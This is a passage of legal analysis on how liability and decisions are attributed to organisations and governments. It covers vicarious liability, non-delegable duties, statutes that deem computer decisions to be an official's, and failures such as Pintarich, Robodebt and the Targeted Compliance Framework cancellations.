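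Australia is now the outlier in requiring employment for vicarious liability. Oxford Law Blogs' *Vicarious Liability Hits a Dead End Down Under* (2025) lists England and Wales, Canada, New Zealand, Ireland and Singapore as places where a relationship akin to employment can be enough. An unpaid elder like Sewell would pass the first stage of the test in England but not in Australia, while the doctor in *Barclays* would fail it in both countries.

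The Australian rule is easier to apply, but an organisation may be able to avoid it by arranging its work differently. Lord Reed defended the English extension partly because it preserved victims' protection when businesses stopped using employment contracts. *Burger* suggests that he may have slightly overestimated this protection in cases of ordinary outsourcing. The two countries differ most over people like priests and elders, who work inside an organisation without being its employees or running a business of their own.

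### Duties that stay with their holder

In *Woodland*, a ten-year-old girl suffered a serious brain injury after getting into difficulties during a school swimming lesson in 2000. The swimming teacher and lifeguard worked for an independent contractor, so the council responsible for the school was not vicariously liable for them. The UK Supreme Court still allowed her to argue that the council owed her a non-delegable duty, meaning it had to ensure that whoever taught her took reasonable care.

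The name is slightly misleading, because the council could delegate the teaching but not its responsibility for the standard of care. If the contractor was careless, the council had broken its own duty, even if it had chosen her carefully.

Lord Sumption wanted to keep this exception narrow so that it would not displace the general rule about contractors. Apart from a separate group of cases about hazardous work, he reserved it for claimants who are especially vulnerable or dependent, such as children, patients and prisoners. The defendant must already have the claimant in its care and have taken on a positive duty to protect her, and she must have no control over how it performs that duty. It must also have delegated part of that duty to someone who performs that part carelessly. A school would not be liable under this exception for the carelessness of the driver of a hired bus or the staff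 of a zoo the pupils visited, because it would not have delegated its control over the children to them.

In February 2026, the High Court of Australia expanded the doctrine considerably in *AA v The Trustees of the Roman Catholic Church* (2026). A priest had sexually abused a boy in 1969. Vicarious liability was no longer available after *Bird*. The New South Wales Court of Appeal had also rejected an ordinary negligence claim, because church authorities could not have foreseen the abuse. As Foster (2026) explains in *Non-delegable duty and intentional torts*, a majority of the High Court held that the diocese had owed the boy a non-delegable duty while he was in a priest's care because of the priest's role. The court overruled its 2003 decision that deliberate wrongs could not breach such a duty.

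Before the judgment in *AA*, Gomes and Mohseni (2025) warned in *Vicarious Liability and the Triumph of Form in Bird* that *Bird* was pushing organisations' liability into a doctrine with insecure foundations, and they wanted legislation to reverse it. Foster regards the result in *AA* as exactly right and sees nothing unusual in strict liability. Gomes and Mohseni's criticism of *Bird* has some force, because a court doesn't avoid much uncertainty by refusing to look beyond employment under one doctrine if it then examines care and control under another. But the boy's claim would have failed without that second doctrine.

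Even so, according to the main judgment in *AA*, the holder of a non-delegable duty is liable for an injury only if the holder or the person doing the work failed to take reasonable care. The person doing the work need not be independently liable. In a 1995 English case about local authorities' child-protection and special-education work, Lord Browne-Wilkinson said, by analogy, that a hospital could breach its own duty through the carelessness of a staff member who owed the patient no separate duty. Foster adds that where a statute imposes a strict duty, the holder can be liable even if the contractor was not at fault.

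A claimant can also sue a principal for ordinary negligence in selecting, training, retaining, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent, which section 7.05 of the Restatement covers. A pub that took on a doorman despite knowing of his convictions for assault might be liable on this ground, even if another company employed him. The claimant has to prove what the pub knew or should have known, and that more care would have prevented the injury. The claimant needs to prove neither when the pub is vicariously liable as his employer.

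### Whose act and knowledge count as a company's

The law needed rules for attributing actions to companies long before anyone worried about software. The facts of *Meridian* (1995) show why Lord Hoffmann needed more than the rules on board decisions, agency and vicarious liability.

Two investment managers at Meridian used its funds to buy 49% of a listed New Zealand company. Under a New Zealand statute, anyone with a substantial holding had to disclose it as soon as they knew, or ought to have known, that they had it. Meridian did not disclose the holding, and its board did not know about the purchase.

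Lord Hoffmann asked whose knowledge the legislature had meant to count. The legislature wanted large investors to identify themselves quickly. If only the board's knowledge counted, a company could defeat that aim, because directors would have an incentive to pay as little attention as possible. He therefore counted the knowledge of the manager who had bought the shares with the company's authority, even though the manager had a corrupt purpose and was hiding the deal from his employers.

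Another statute can lead to a different answer. In a 1971 case about a misleading price in a Tesco supermarket, the House of Lords held that the store manager's carelessness was not Tesco's own. The statute gave a defence to a business that had taken proper precautions, and Tesco's senior management had done so by setting up a system of checks. Lord Hoffmann later said that a lorry driver's recklessness would not automatically make his employer guilty of manslaughter, even though the employer had authorised him to drive.

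*Direct and Vicarious Liability of Corporations* (Edelman, 2023), a chapter by an Australian High Court judge, describes how a person's act and mental state can be attributed to a company. A company can therefore know and intend things without a mind of its own, provided that some human knew or intended them. In *Meridian*, somebody at the company undoubtedly knew about the shares, and the difficulty was deciding whether the managers' knowledge or the board's counted as the company's.

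### The principal's act, or another person's wrong

The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 326* (2024) explains that most of the judges in *Bird* thought lawyers had been using "vicarious liability" for three different things. Under agency, the legal agent's act counts as the principal's. A non-delegable duty is the defendant's own, so liability for breaching it is direct. In true vicarious liability, the act remains the employee's, and only the liability passes to the employer.

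If the retailer in Case B had used human staff, the difference would affect how the customer and the supplier argued their claims. Suppose a clerk promised the customer a refund that the retailer's policy did not allow. If the clerk had apparent authority, the promise would count as the retailer's, and the customer would not have to show that the clerk had done anything wrong.

Now suppose a technician deleted the supplier's data. To make the retailer vicariously liable, the supplier would have to prove that the technician had committed a tort, such as carelessly deleting files he should have checked. If he had taken reasonable care and deleted the data by accident, he would have committed no tort, and the supplier would need another basis for its claim against the retailer, such as a contract or the retailer's own negligence.

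## Statutes that treat a computer's decision as a person's, from 1998

The Carltona principle, agency and vicarious liability all depend on a human being having acted, but when a benefits office calculates payments by computer, there may be no such person behind most of its decisions. Since 1998, legislatures have filled this gap with deeming provisions, which treat a computer's decision as a person's.

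The standard Australian version is section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act 1999, a two-sentence provision that Jobberns and Guihot (2024) reprint in full in *Digital Governance and Neoliberalism*. It allows the Secretary, the civil servant who heads the department, to arrange for the use of computer programs under the Secretary's control for any purpose for which the Secretary may make decisions under social security law. A decision that a program makes under such an arrangement "is taken to be a decision made by the Secretary".

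### The first provisions

Under section 2 of the UK's *Social Security Act 1998*, an officer acting under the Secretary of State's authority may make benefit decisions that fall to the Secretary of State, and so may "a computer for whose operation such an officer is responsible". Where a contractor may make such a decision, so may a computer that the contractor is responsible for operating.

This puts the computer in a similar position to the Carltona official. The section has no "taken to be" clause and presumably needs none, because the decision belongs to the Secretary of State whether the officer or the computer makes it. The officer is responsible for operating the computer, which is narrower than being responsible for each decision. The section doesn't require the department to tell a claimant who that officer is. The legal magazine Counsel points out that Parliament passed the Act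 long before large language models were in general use. Parliament has since added newer benefits, including universal credit, to those covered, but has not changed the wording about computers.

The Department for Work and Pensions insisted that it did not make automated decisions and only automated rules-based processing steps, according to *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE. If so, a human still decides each case and the power in section 2 is little used. But a claimant may find it hard to tell a processing step from a decision when the step determines the result. JUSTICE also thought automation was clearly causing significant errors in many cases.

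The Australian Parliament added section 6A in 2001, through a bill on recovering overpaid benefits. In its explanatory memorandum, the government said computer programs could effectively exercise many of the powers in social security law. It also expected automatic deductions to be a cheap way to collect debts. Section 495A of the Migration Act, which gives the immigration minister a similar power, dates from the same year, according to the lawyers' journal LSJ.

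### Why a statute seemed necessary

Departments wanted the programs for efficiency. They needed legislation to run them because of a worry that only a person could legally exercise a power that a statute gives to the Secretary. Melissa Perry, an Australian judge whose work Jobberns and Guihot discuss, asks who would have made the decision if a computer legally cannot: the Secretary, the computer or the programmer.

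The Administrative Review Council, which advised the Australian government on administrative law, published *Automated Assistance in Administrative Decision Making* in 2004. The report distinguished systems that help an official decide from systems that make the decision themselves. It recommended that legislation authorise the second kind, because their decisions might otherwise break the legal rules on who is allowed to decide.

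According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), the Council thought modern legislation made human error likely. Officials had to apply ambiguous and frequently amended provisions, sometimes with different versions for different dates, in offices with high staff turnover and limited training. A well-designed program could apply the right version every time. But the Council wanted computers to make final decisions only where the law left no discretion. According to CIO's news report on the review, *Government review finds humans better experts than software*, the Council also recommended that humans keep control of decisions and responsibility for them.

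The report came three years after section 6A, so it could not have prompted the first Australian provisions, but Senate committees still often rely on it when they examine bills. Its 27 principles became the basis of the government's practical guide for agencies, now the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025).

Deeming also preserves existing rights of appeal. Statutes usually let people challenge the decision of a particular office-holder, so a decision that belonged to nobody might escape review. The government said the deeming clause in its Paid Parental Leave Bill of 2010 was meant to preserve these rights. Jobberns and Guihot find that explanation incomplete and possibly misleading. The clause also gives the computer's output its legal force.

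These provisions are now common. In November 2024 the Attorney-General's Department counted 46 federal Acts that authorise automated decision-making. Jobberns and Guihot had found only 35 pieces of legislation, probably in part because they searched for phrases such as "use of computer programs", while some Acts refer to "electronic means" or "processes". They also read the explanatory memoranda and parliamentary speeches, and found that most of the provisions had passed with little or no debate. Thirteen of the bills were omnibus bills, which combined the provisions with unrelated changes.

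A count of Acts shows how often Parliament has allowed automation, but not how often agencies use it. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026), a paper by Australia's privacy and information regulator, describes a search of the websites of 23 agencies with statutory authority to automate. Only four disclosed, in the information they must publish about their operations, that they used automation for decisions. Outside sources suggested that two more probably did, and the regulator could not tell whether the other 17 did.

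### Who arranges, who controls and who decides

Section 101B of Australia's *National Health Act 1953*, which applies to subsidised medicines, is more detailed than section 6A. The table compares the four statutes.

| Provision | Who controls the computer | Whose decision it is | Correction under the provision | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Social Security Act, section 2 | The officer or contractor responsible for its operation | The Secretary of State's, by implication | None | None |
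| Social Security (Administration) Act, section 6A | The Secretary | The Secretary's | None | None |
| Migration Act, sections 495A and 495B | The minister | The minister's | The minister may substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant | None |
| National Health Act, section 101B | The Secretary or the Chief Executive Medicare | That of whoever arranged for the program: the minister, the Secretary or the Chief Executive Medicare | That person may replace an incorrect decision | None |

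Under section 6A, the Secretary arranges the program's use, controls it and counts as the decision-maker. Other Acts split these roles. Under section 101B, the minister can arrange the use of a program that the Secretary controls, and the minister is taken to have made its decisions. In Australian child support law, the Secretary arranges the program's use, but a Registrar controls it and is taken to have made its decisions. The child support rule fits *Bourgass* better than section 101B does, because *Bourgass* tied responsibility for a decision to the power to direct it.

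Section 6A does not define control, and the meaning could matter in court because a decision counts as the Secretary's only if it is made under a proper arrangement. If control meant being able to foresee or stop each output, the mistaken decisions that people challenge might not count as the Secretary's. A court would more likely ask whether the department runs the program and can change it or switch it off. A claimant who doubted the department's control would want to see the arrangement, but section 6A does not require anyone to write it down or publish it.

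### Which decisions the program may make

Section 6A covers every decision the Secretary may make under social security law, whether or not it involves judgement. Section 101B also covers exercising a power, complying with an obligation, and anything else related to a decision.

Broad wording lets departments introduce new systems without going back to Parliament. Levingston (2014), in *DIBP administrative decisions by computer*, traces Australia's electronic visa system to section 495A. In 2012 a senator asked what authority the immigration department had for using a computer program in SkillSelect, its system for inviting skilled migrants to apply for visas. The department answered, in Parliament of Australia's *Question Taken on Notice* (2012), that section 495A already covered the minister's power to issue invitations.

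An AI agent probably counts as a "computer program" too. The ordinary meaning of the phrase is wide, and the government has said that it includes AI and machine learning where it appears in recent privacy legislation. That is a different statute, though, and the drafters in 2001 had simpler programs in mind. According to the Attorney-General's Department, most automated decisions in the federal government still come from fairly simple rules-based systems.

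Parliament took a narrower approach in the *Agriculture Legislation Amendment (Streamlining Administration) Act 2021*, which added section 541A to the Biosecurity Act. The Director of Biosecurity must specify in a legislative instrument which provisions a computer program may make decisions under, who may use the program, and on what conditions. An importer can therefore check whether the law allowed a computer to make a particular decision about a cargo.

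### What "taken to be" does

The deeming words create a legal fiction by treating the program's decision about a claimant as the Secretary's own, even though the Secretary may know nothing about her. Will Bateman, a legal scholar cited by Jobberns and Guihot, sees a mismatch between such clauses and established public law, but thinks a court applying the ordinary rules of interpretation would give the clause priority.

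A computer's decision that the statute treats as the Secretary's may still be unlawful. The Attorney-General's Department points out that the requirements of administrative law apply whether a human or a computer decides, and that a decision that breaches them may be invalid. If the program ignores something the statute makes relevant, the Secretary is taken to have made a defective decision.

If a statute requires the Secretary to be "satisfied" of something, the older clauses also leave unclear whether deeming a computer's decision to be the Secretary's means deeming the Secretary to have been satisfied. Section 541A expressly allows an electronic decision "without any state of mind being formed", but the Director must take reasonable steps to ensure that each electronic decision rests on grounds on which a human biosecurity officer could have made it, and that electronic decisions are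 consistent with the objects of the Act.

### Correcting a wrong decision

A power to substitute a decision lets a human replace the computer's answer without waiting for an appeal. Under section 101B, the responsible person may do so if satisfied that the computer's decision is "incorrect". This test works well when the law allows only one right answer, but is less useful when several answers are lawful and the program's is harsh. Section 541A is wider, since any biosecurity officer may replace an electronic decision if another would be "more appropriate in the circumstances". An electronic decision also has no effect to the extent that it conflicts with an earlier human decision about the same goods.

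Section 495B of the Migration Act allows a computer's decision to be replaced only with one more favourable to the applicant. The Attorney-General's Department thinks such a limit may suit cases where a second decision could unfairly harm someone and computer errors are unlikely to produce windfalls. The limit protects people who have relied on a mistake in their favour, at some cost in public money.

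Most Australian provisions do not require anyone who finds an error to correct it. Most also leave unclear when a substituted decision takes effect. That date could determine whether a benefits claimant receives the payments she has already missed or only future ones.

Substitution is separate from review by a tribunal, which can reconsider the whole case. The note to section 101B refers to the part of the Act under which people can seek review of a substituted decision. For the original decision, deeming gives the claimant an identifiable decision-maker to challenge. According to the law firm Hall & Wilcox's *Automated decision-making*, the bill for Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal also defined "decision maker" broadly, as a fallback for cases where automation makes it uncertain who decided.

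Attributing a computer's decision to the head of an agency can also affect rights of review, because some review routes depend on whether the head decided the matter in person. Under section 541A, a computer's decision counts as the Director's, but not as one the Director made "personally" for the purposes of review. The drafters apparently wanted to keep the importer's rights of review unchanged.

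### Drafting policy in 2026

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel drafts Australia's federal legislation. Its current *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making*, last updated in March 2026, advises departments on what a new provision should contain. According to the note, a system that makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express legislative authority. The provision must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility for the decision. Drafters typically do this with the words "taken to be made by".

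The Office then lists the usual nominees: the minister, a senior official such as the Secretary or chief executive, or, where an entity has its own legal personality, "the entity itself". Such an entity is a legal person but not a natural one, so the last option contradicts the rule it is supposed to illustrate. The November 2025 version has the same wording, so this is not a recent editing slip. Acts of 2009 and 2011 use the entity option, treating a computer's decisions on consumer credit and business names as those of ASIC, the corporate regulator.

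A partial explanation is that the nominee should be whoever holds the power under the legislation. If Parliament has given a licensing power to ASIC, treating the computer's decision as the chair's could attribute it to someone who doesn't hold that power. Whether the respondent is ASIC or the holder of an office makes little difference to someone bringing an appeal, and in both cases there is still a respondent when individuals leave.

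The difference matters more for accountability. A parliamentary committee can question a departmental Secretary about a faulty program, and the government can replace the Secretary. With ASIC, as with Lord Hoffmann's company, another rule is needed to attribute the entity's decision to a human. The Office's general requirement of a natural person therefore seems better. Drafters could keep both benefits by attributing the decision to the entity and separately naming the office responsible for the program. The note would not prevent this, because it is expressly a starting point for departments and not official policy.

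The March version is also much shorter than the one it replaced, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2025). In the November version, the Office called it good practice to publish the arrangement, the decisions it covered and the checks on the system's quality, and to tell each affected person that a computer had made the decision. The Office also expected provisions to include a power of substitution. In March it kept only a general expectation of "transparency requirements and safeguards" and referred departments to the Attorney-General's Department for details.

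That department has been working on a standard framework to replace the piecemeal provisions, as the royal commission on the Robodebt debt-recovery scheme recommended in 2023. The government asked the Attorney-General to lead the work, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. An alternative reached Parliament in September 2026 as a private member's bill. The bill, described in Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, a power to override them, and a right to quick review.

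From 10 December 2026, a new transparency duty will require agencies and larger businesses to describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computers make using personal information. The OAIC acknowledges that the duty does not give individuals notice that a computer decided their own case, or a right to request information about it.

### A suspension that needs only arithmetic

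Suppose the statute in Case A requires the benefits agency to suspend a claimant's payment for any month in which they earn more than £1,200. A standard deeming provision treats the computer's decisions as those of the agency's chief executive. One claimant earned £1,130, but the AI agent counted a £100 payslip twice, calculated her earnings as £1,230 and suspended her payment.

She can tell at once whose decision it was, without finding out how the software works or whether an official saw her file. The attribution holds even though the decision was wrong, because the clause covers the program's incorrect decisions as well as its correct ones. The absence of a human mind also does little harm here, because the rule has only one right answer and anyone with her payslips can work it out. If the provision includes a power like the one in section 101B, the chief executive can replace the suspension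 with the correct decision, though she may get no compensation.

She cannot learn from the clause who built the software, who tested it on duplicate payslips or who was supposed to notice when suspensions rose. She can win her appeal without knowing this, but she would need to know it to sue a careless supplier or to show that the agency had ignored warnings. The Commonwealth Ombudsman advises agencies to make sure they can document and explain automated decisions, and reminds them that they remain responsible for managing the risks when they hire an outside supplier. But this is guidance, and the standard clause does not make it a legal duty.

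The other people affected are in a worse position. Suppose the same fault causes all 100 of the agency's wrong suspensions each day, and ten of each day's claimants complain. The chief executive corrects those ten, so after five working days 450 people are still wrongly suspended. A standard provision does not require anyone to look for them. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, similarly concludes that the recent Australian reforms, as a whole, restored adequate ways to correct individual errors but neglected system-wide harm from automation.

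If the chief executive had a duty like the one in section 541A, to take reasonable steps to ensure that the program's decisions rested on proper grounds, claimants would have a legal basis for asking what testing the agency had done. But section 541A does not specify what happens to a decision if the Director fails to take those steps, so even a claimant who proved that nobody had tested the software might have to argue separately that her suspension was invalid.

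## Automated government decisions that went wrong, 2015 to 2025

Between 2015 and 2025, Australian agencies automated a lot of work, some of it under a deeming provision and some without one. Three of the resulting failures left detailed public records. One affected a single taxpayer, another affected about 433,000 people who had received benefits, and the most recent affected 964 job seekers whose payments stopped.

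### A tax letter that was not a decision

*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a Federal Court of Australia case, began with an overdue tax bill. In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed A$1,156,787.72, of which about A$821,000 was tax and about A$335,000 was interest for late payment. His accountant asked the Australian Taxation Office to waive all the interest. The request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart who could exercise a Deputy Commissioner's powers in the Deputy Commissioner's name.

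Mr Pintarich recalled the officer, Mr Celantano, telling him by telephone that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". Mr Pintarich asked for that in writing to take to his bank. According to the note Mr Celantano made at the time, he had told Mr Pintarich to pay the tax in full while the office considered the interest.

Mr Celantano keyed some details into a template for bulk letters, and the computer system produced a letter and sent it under the Deputy Commissioner's name. Mr Celantano did not read it first. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. This was about $318,000 less than the full debt. Mr Celantano had not meant to include the sentence about interest and could not explain in court how it got into the letter.

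The bank relied on the letter when it lent Mr Pintarich the money, and he paid the office on time. In May 2015 the office refused to waive most of the interest and demanded another $344,604.90. In August it told him that it had issued the letter in error, and in 2016 it agreed to waive part of the interest.

Both sides accepted that if the office had waived the interest in December 2014, it could not reverse the waiver later, so the case depended on whether the letter was a decision. The court held, by two to one, that it was not.

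The majority, Moshinsky and Derrington JJ, read the letter as Mr Pintarich had, as an offer to settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward act that expresses the conclusion. They took this test from a 1999 refugee case in which a tribunal member had clearly made up his mind, and the dispute was whether he had done enough to make the result final. In Mr Pintarich's case, the letter was an outward act, but Mr Celantano had reached no conclusion. He had not considered the request because he believed he could not waive more than $75,000, a limit that came only from internal policy and did not restrict his legal authority.

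The two judges accepted that the result might seem unfair. They thought the situation was unlikely to arise often, and pointed out that an agency would usually need evidence before it could disown its letter.

Kerr J dissented. He thought the idea that a decision involves a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". He would have asked whether the officer was following the agency's normal practices, and whether the world at large would understand the outward act as a decision. He compared Mr Celantano to an official who dictates a letter and signs a wrongly typed version without checking it. Such an official could not later say that the letter was not a decision. Kerr J also doubted the problem would stay rare as agencies automated more work, and he was concerned about the bank, which might not have lent the money without the letter.

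Kerr J's test is better for outsiders, who can read a letter but cannot know what an official was thinking. It resembles apparent authority in private law, which also depends on what the principal showed the outsider. The test would not have bound the office to every computer error, because Kerr J distinguished between whether a decision exists and whether it is valid. The Deputy Commissioner could have argued that the December decision was so defective that he was free to make it again, but he chose not to. Mr Pintarich raised contract and estoppel (a rule that can stop people from going back on a statement that someone else has relied on) only when the judges suggested them during the appeal. The court refused to hear them so late because the office might have called different evidence at trial.

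Nobody in the case relied on a deeming provision. Without one, the output of a fully automated system might not count as anyone's decision under the majority's test, because no one goes through a mental process. Whether this hurts the citizen depends on the output. In Case A, a claimant could argue that nobody had suspended her payments and that she was still entitled to them. The lack of a decision hurt Mr Pintarich, because the output was in his favour and he had borrowed money to act on it.

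A provision like section 6A might not have helped him either, because the tax office could have replied that it used this program to write letters, not to waive interest.

### Debts calculated from average income

In Robodebt, nobody doubted that the Australian federal government was the one claiming the debts. The dispute was about whether it had any right to the money and who had known that it did not.

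Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, but the Department of Human Services averaged income figures from the tax office over a longer period. The program then compared this average with the earnings the person had reported. According to the Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), this was unreliable because many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work, so their average income is unlikely to match what they earned in a particular fortnight.

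Suppose a woman had no work for the first half of a year, truthfully reported no income and received benefits. She then found a job and earned $2,000 a fortnight for the remaining 13 fortnights, or $26,000 in all. Averaging turned this into $1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so she appeared to have failed to report $13,000 while on benefits.

The department asked people in her position to explain the difference, and if they did not, it treated them as owing a debt. It took money from their later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts, and used private debt collectors. The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

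During a class action, the Commonwealth admitted it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated by averaging alone. In 2021 the court declared such decisions invalid and approved a $112 million settlement in addition to refunds. Murphy J thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. But he saw little evidence that they had known the scheme was unlawful, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

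### Who was responsible for Robodebt

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, began in 2022 and reported in July 2023. Catherine Holmes, a former judge, led it. The commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the Commonwealth, many of which had not come out in the class action.

The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) quotes the commission's findings. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document noting advice that the scheme would need new legislation. By early March, officials had drafted a Cabinet proposal stating that no legislation was needed. It did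 not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the method of assessing income would stay the same.

The commission found that Mr Morrison "allowed Cabinet to be misled" because he did not ask why the advice had apparently changed. It found that a later minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. In the commission's view, it was apparent by early 2017 that the scheme was unfair and probably illegal, and the government should have abandoned it or changed it drastically. The scheme continued for more than two and a half years after that. While it ran, tribunal members repeatedly rejected averaging in individual cases, but the department kept using it.

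The commission also described institutional causes. The government expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, and senior officials knew that Mr Morrison wanted savings and a crackdown on welfare fraud. Pressure spread down through management. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the scheme while it was running, but the commission found that the Ombudsman's report had been obtained by deception involving the Department of Social Services.

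A sealed chapter of the commission's report recommended referring individuals for civil and criminal prosecution. The New Daily (2023) reported that parts of the report went to the federal police, the anti-corruption commission, the public service commission and a lawyers' professional body, and that nobody had disclosed the individuals' names. The Australian Government's response placed "ultimate responsibility" on ministers of the former government but acknowledged serious failings in the public service. The government had an obvious political interest in blaming its predecessors, although the commission's findings support much of what it said.

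In Recommendation 17.1, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the Commonwealth to consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. It said that people should have a clear way to seek review of an automated decision, that departmental websites should explain in plain language how the process works, and that agencies should make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. In a companion recommendation, it proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. According to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*, the government committed only to considering the legal framework and the audit body.

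### The second Robodebt settlement

The commission's documents led to the class action being reopened. In September 2024 Nathan Knox and David Mandell, two members of the original class, asked for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement so that they could add a claim for misfeasance in public office. To prove this tort, claimants must show that an official exceeded his or her powers knowingly or with reckless indifference, and intended, foresaw or was recklessly indifferent to the resulting harm.

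The claim identified five senior officials by their positions, including the Secretary of the Department of Human Services and its chief counsel. The Commonwealth agreed to a new settlement in 2025, so no court decided whether any of the five had committed the tort.

When Beach J approved the settlement in June 2026, he said that the case would mainly have been about what individual officials knew, but that making the Commonwealth liable for what they did would have been "smooth sailing". The officials were its employees and had been doing their jobs, so vicarious liability would apply. Alternatively, agency principles could make their acts the Commonwealth's own, because it had authorised the scheme or later ratified it. No trial tested these remarks, but they follow from the ordinary rules, which make it much easier to attribute an automated scheme to an institution than to prove what a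 particular person inside it knew.

The Commonwealth will pay up to $548.5 million, including $475 million for compensation. According to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026), about 125,000 people had registered. People from whom the Commonwealth recovered unlawful debts can generally take a fixed $1,750 without proving loss. Others can receive $1,000 if they show the debt caused loss. People who think they lost more can ask for an individual assessment, which allows up to $50,000 for a psychiatric illness. If the debts contributed to a person's death, some relatives who became ill as a result can also claim. People who received a Robodebt notice receive nothing if the department calculated their debts from their own income records.

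Australia's benefits agency, Services Australia, expects fixed payments from the new robodebt settlement to run from October 2026 to March 2027, according to its page *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026. It expects payments that follow individual assessment to begin in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

Compensation can count as income under the benefits rules, so some victims might have had their benefits reduced after receiving it. Parliament prevented this with the Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill, which passed on 17 September 2026 and received royal assent the next day. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) says it exempts the payments from social security and veterans' income tests and from several rules on recovering compensation. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be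 exempt from tax* adds that legislation and regulations would also exempt the payments from tax. The Act protects the value of the compensation but does not identify who was at fault.

### A discretion that the software left out

Another automated benefits system had begun to produce unlawful decisions fifteen months before the royal commission reported. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, requires job seekers to do things such as apply for jobs and attend appointments. Those who repeatedly fail to do so without a good reason can enter a "penalty zone". If they fail a third time there, their payments are cancelled, and they lose four weeks' payments and have to apply again.

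The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examines what happened after Parliament changed "must" to "may" in the law on penalties for job seekers. Until 8 April 2022, the Secretary of the employment department had to impose the penalty if a job seeker persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. From that date the Secretary had a choice, so someone had to consider whether cancellation was the right response in the particular case. The government's explanation gave the example of a person who misses a morning appointment but turns up later the same day.

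The process stayed the same when the law changed. An officer at Services Australia decided whether the job seeker had a reasonable excuse. If not, the officer recorded the failure on the computer system, and the software cancelled the payment immediately. This had worked under the old law, which required a penalty once the officer had rejected the excuse. The new law called for a further judgement between rejecting the excuse and imposing the penalty, but nobody made it. The officers considered only the excuse, and the software had no step for considering anything else.

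The system cancelled 964 people's payments in this way between April 2022 and July 2024. Some accounts give the figure as 9,642 because they read the mark for footnote 2 as part of the number. A person had considered part of every case, but this did not prevent the error. No one genuinely exercised discretion, as in *Hague*, where the regional director automatically approved continued segregation.

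The Ombudsman concluded that the cancellations were unlawful. This conclusion is an official opinion, not a court ruling, but the employment department accepted all of the Ombudsman's recommendations. It was reviewing each cancellation and arranging compensation.

### How the mistake survived

The employment department wrote the policy, and Services Australia ran the payments. The department's policy team thought its lawyers understood how the automation worked when they drafted the amendment, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the amendment would do. Each team therefore relied on the other to notice that the software no longer matched the law. The lawyers later said they had never designed the amendment to support automated decisions.

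In April 2021, while the bill was still in draft, Services Australia asked what removing "must" would mean and called a meeting "critically important". After the meeting, the department wrote that the amendment was meant to support existing processes, not change them. Services Australia raised no further concerns, and it could not give the Ombudsman any record of how it had reached its view.

Later checks were also unlikely to find the problem. The department tested its software against business rules, and the Ombudsman could not be satisfied that anyone also checked it against the legislation. If the rules left out the discretion, software that also left it out would pass the tests. Services Australia had a system for finding decisions that the law did not support, but its staff assumed that the automatic cancellations were lawful.

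External lawyers spotted the error in September 2023 while advising on another matter. The department took almost six weeks to ask formally for advice and received a draft in March 2024. It stopped the cancellations on 4 July, without a public announcement. The Ombudsman thought the draft gave the department enough reason to act, and that by waiting, the department had passed the risk to job seekers.

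Two other faults in the same system kept 1,165 job seekers in the penalty zone for too long. The repairs for those faults caused another, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people. In June 2025 the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system and could not give assurance about the integrity of its decisions.

Parliament had tried to guard against some of these risks by also requiring the Secretary, under the 2022 Act, to make a "digital protections framework" covering natural justice, transparency, freedom from bias and other safeguards. Three years later, the Secretary still had not made one. After the Robodebt report, the department postponed the framework to make it consistent with the government-wide reforms that the royal commission had recommended. The department could reasonably expect to have to revise the framework, but that was a poor reason to leave people without the protections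 in the meantime. As the Ombudsman pointed out, the Secretary could have made the framework and amended it later.

### What section 6A did not settle

Section 6A of the Social Security (Administration) Act was in force during both Robodebt and the unlawful cancellations. The Ombudsman mentions it only in a footnote and does not treat it as the cause of the error or as a defence.

If section 6A did apply, a job seeker could identify the employment department's Secretary as the legal decision-maker for a cancelled payment. But the Secretary still had to exercise the new discretion, and the software did not do that for her. Section 6A could not have made the Robodebt debts lawful either, because even if it attributed a debt calculation to a Secretary, average income was not a lawful basis for the debt.

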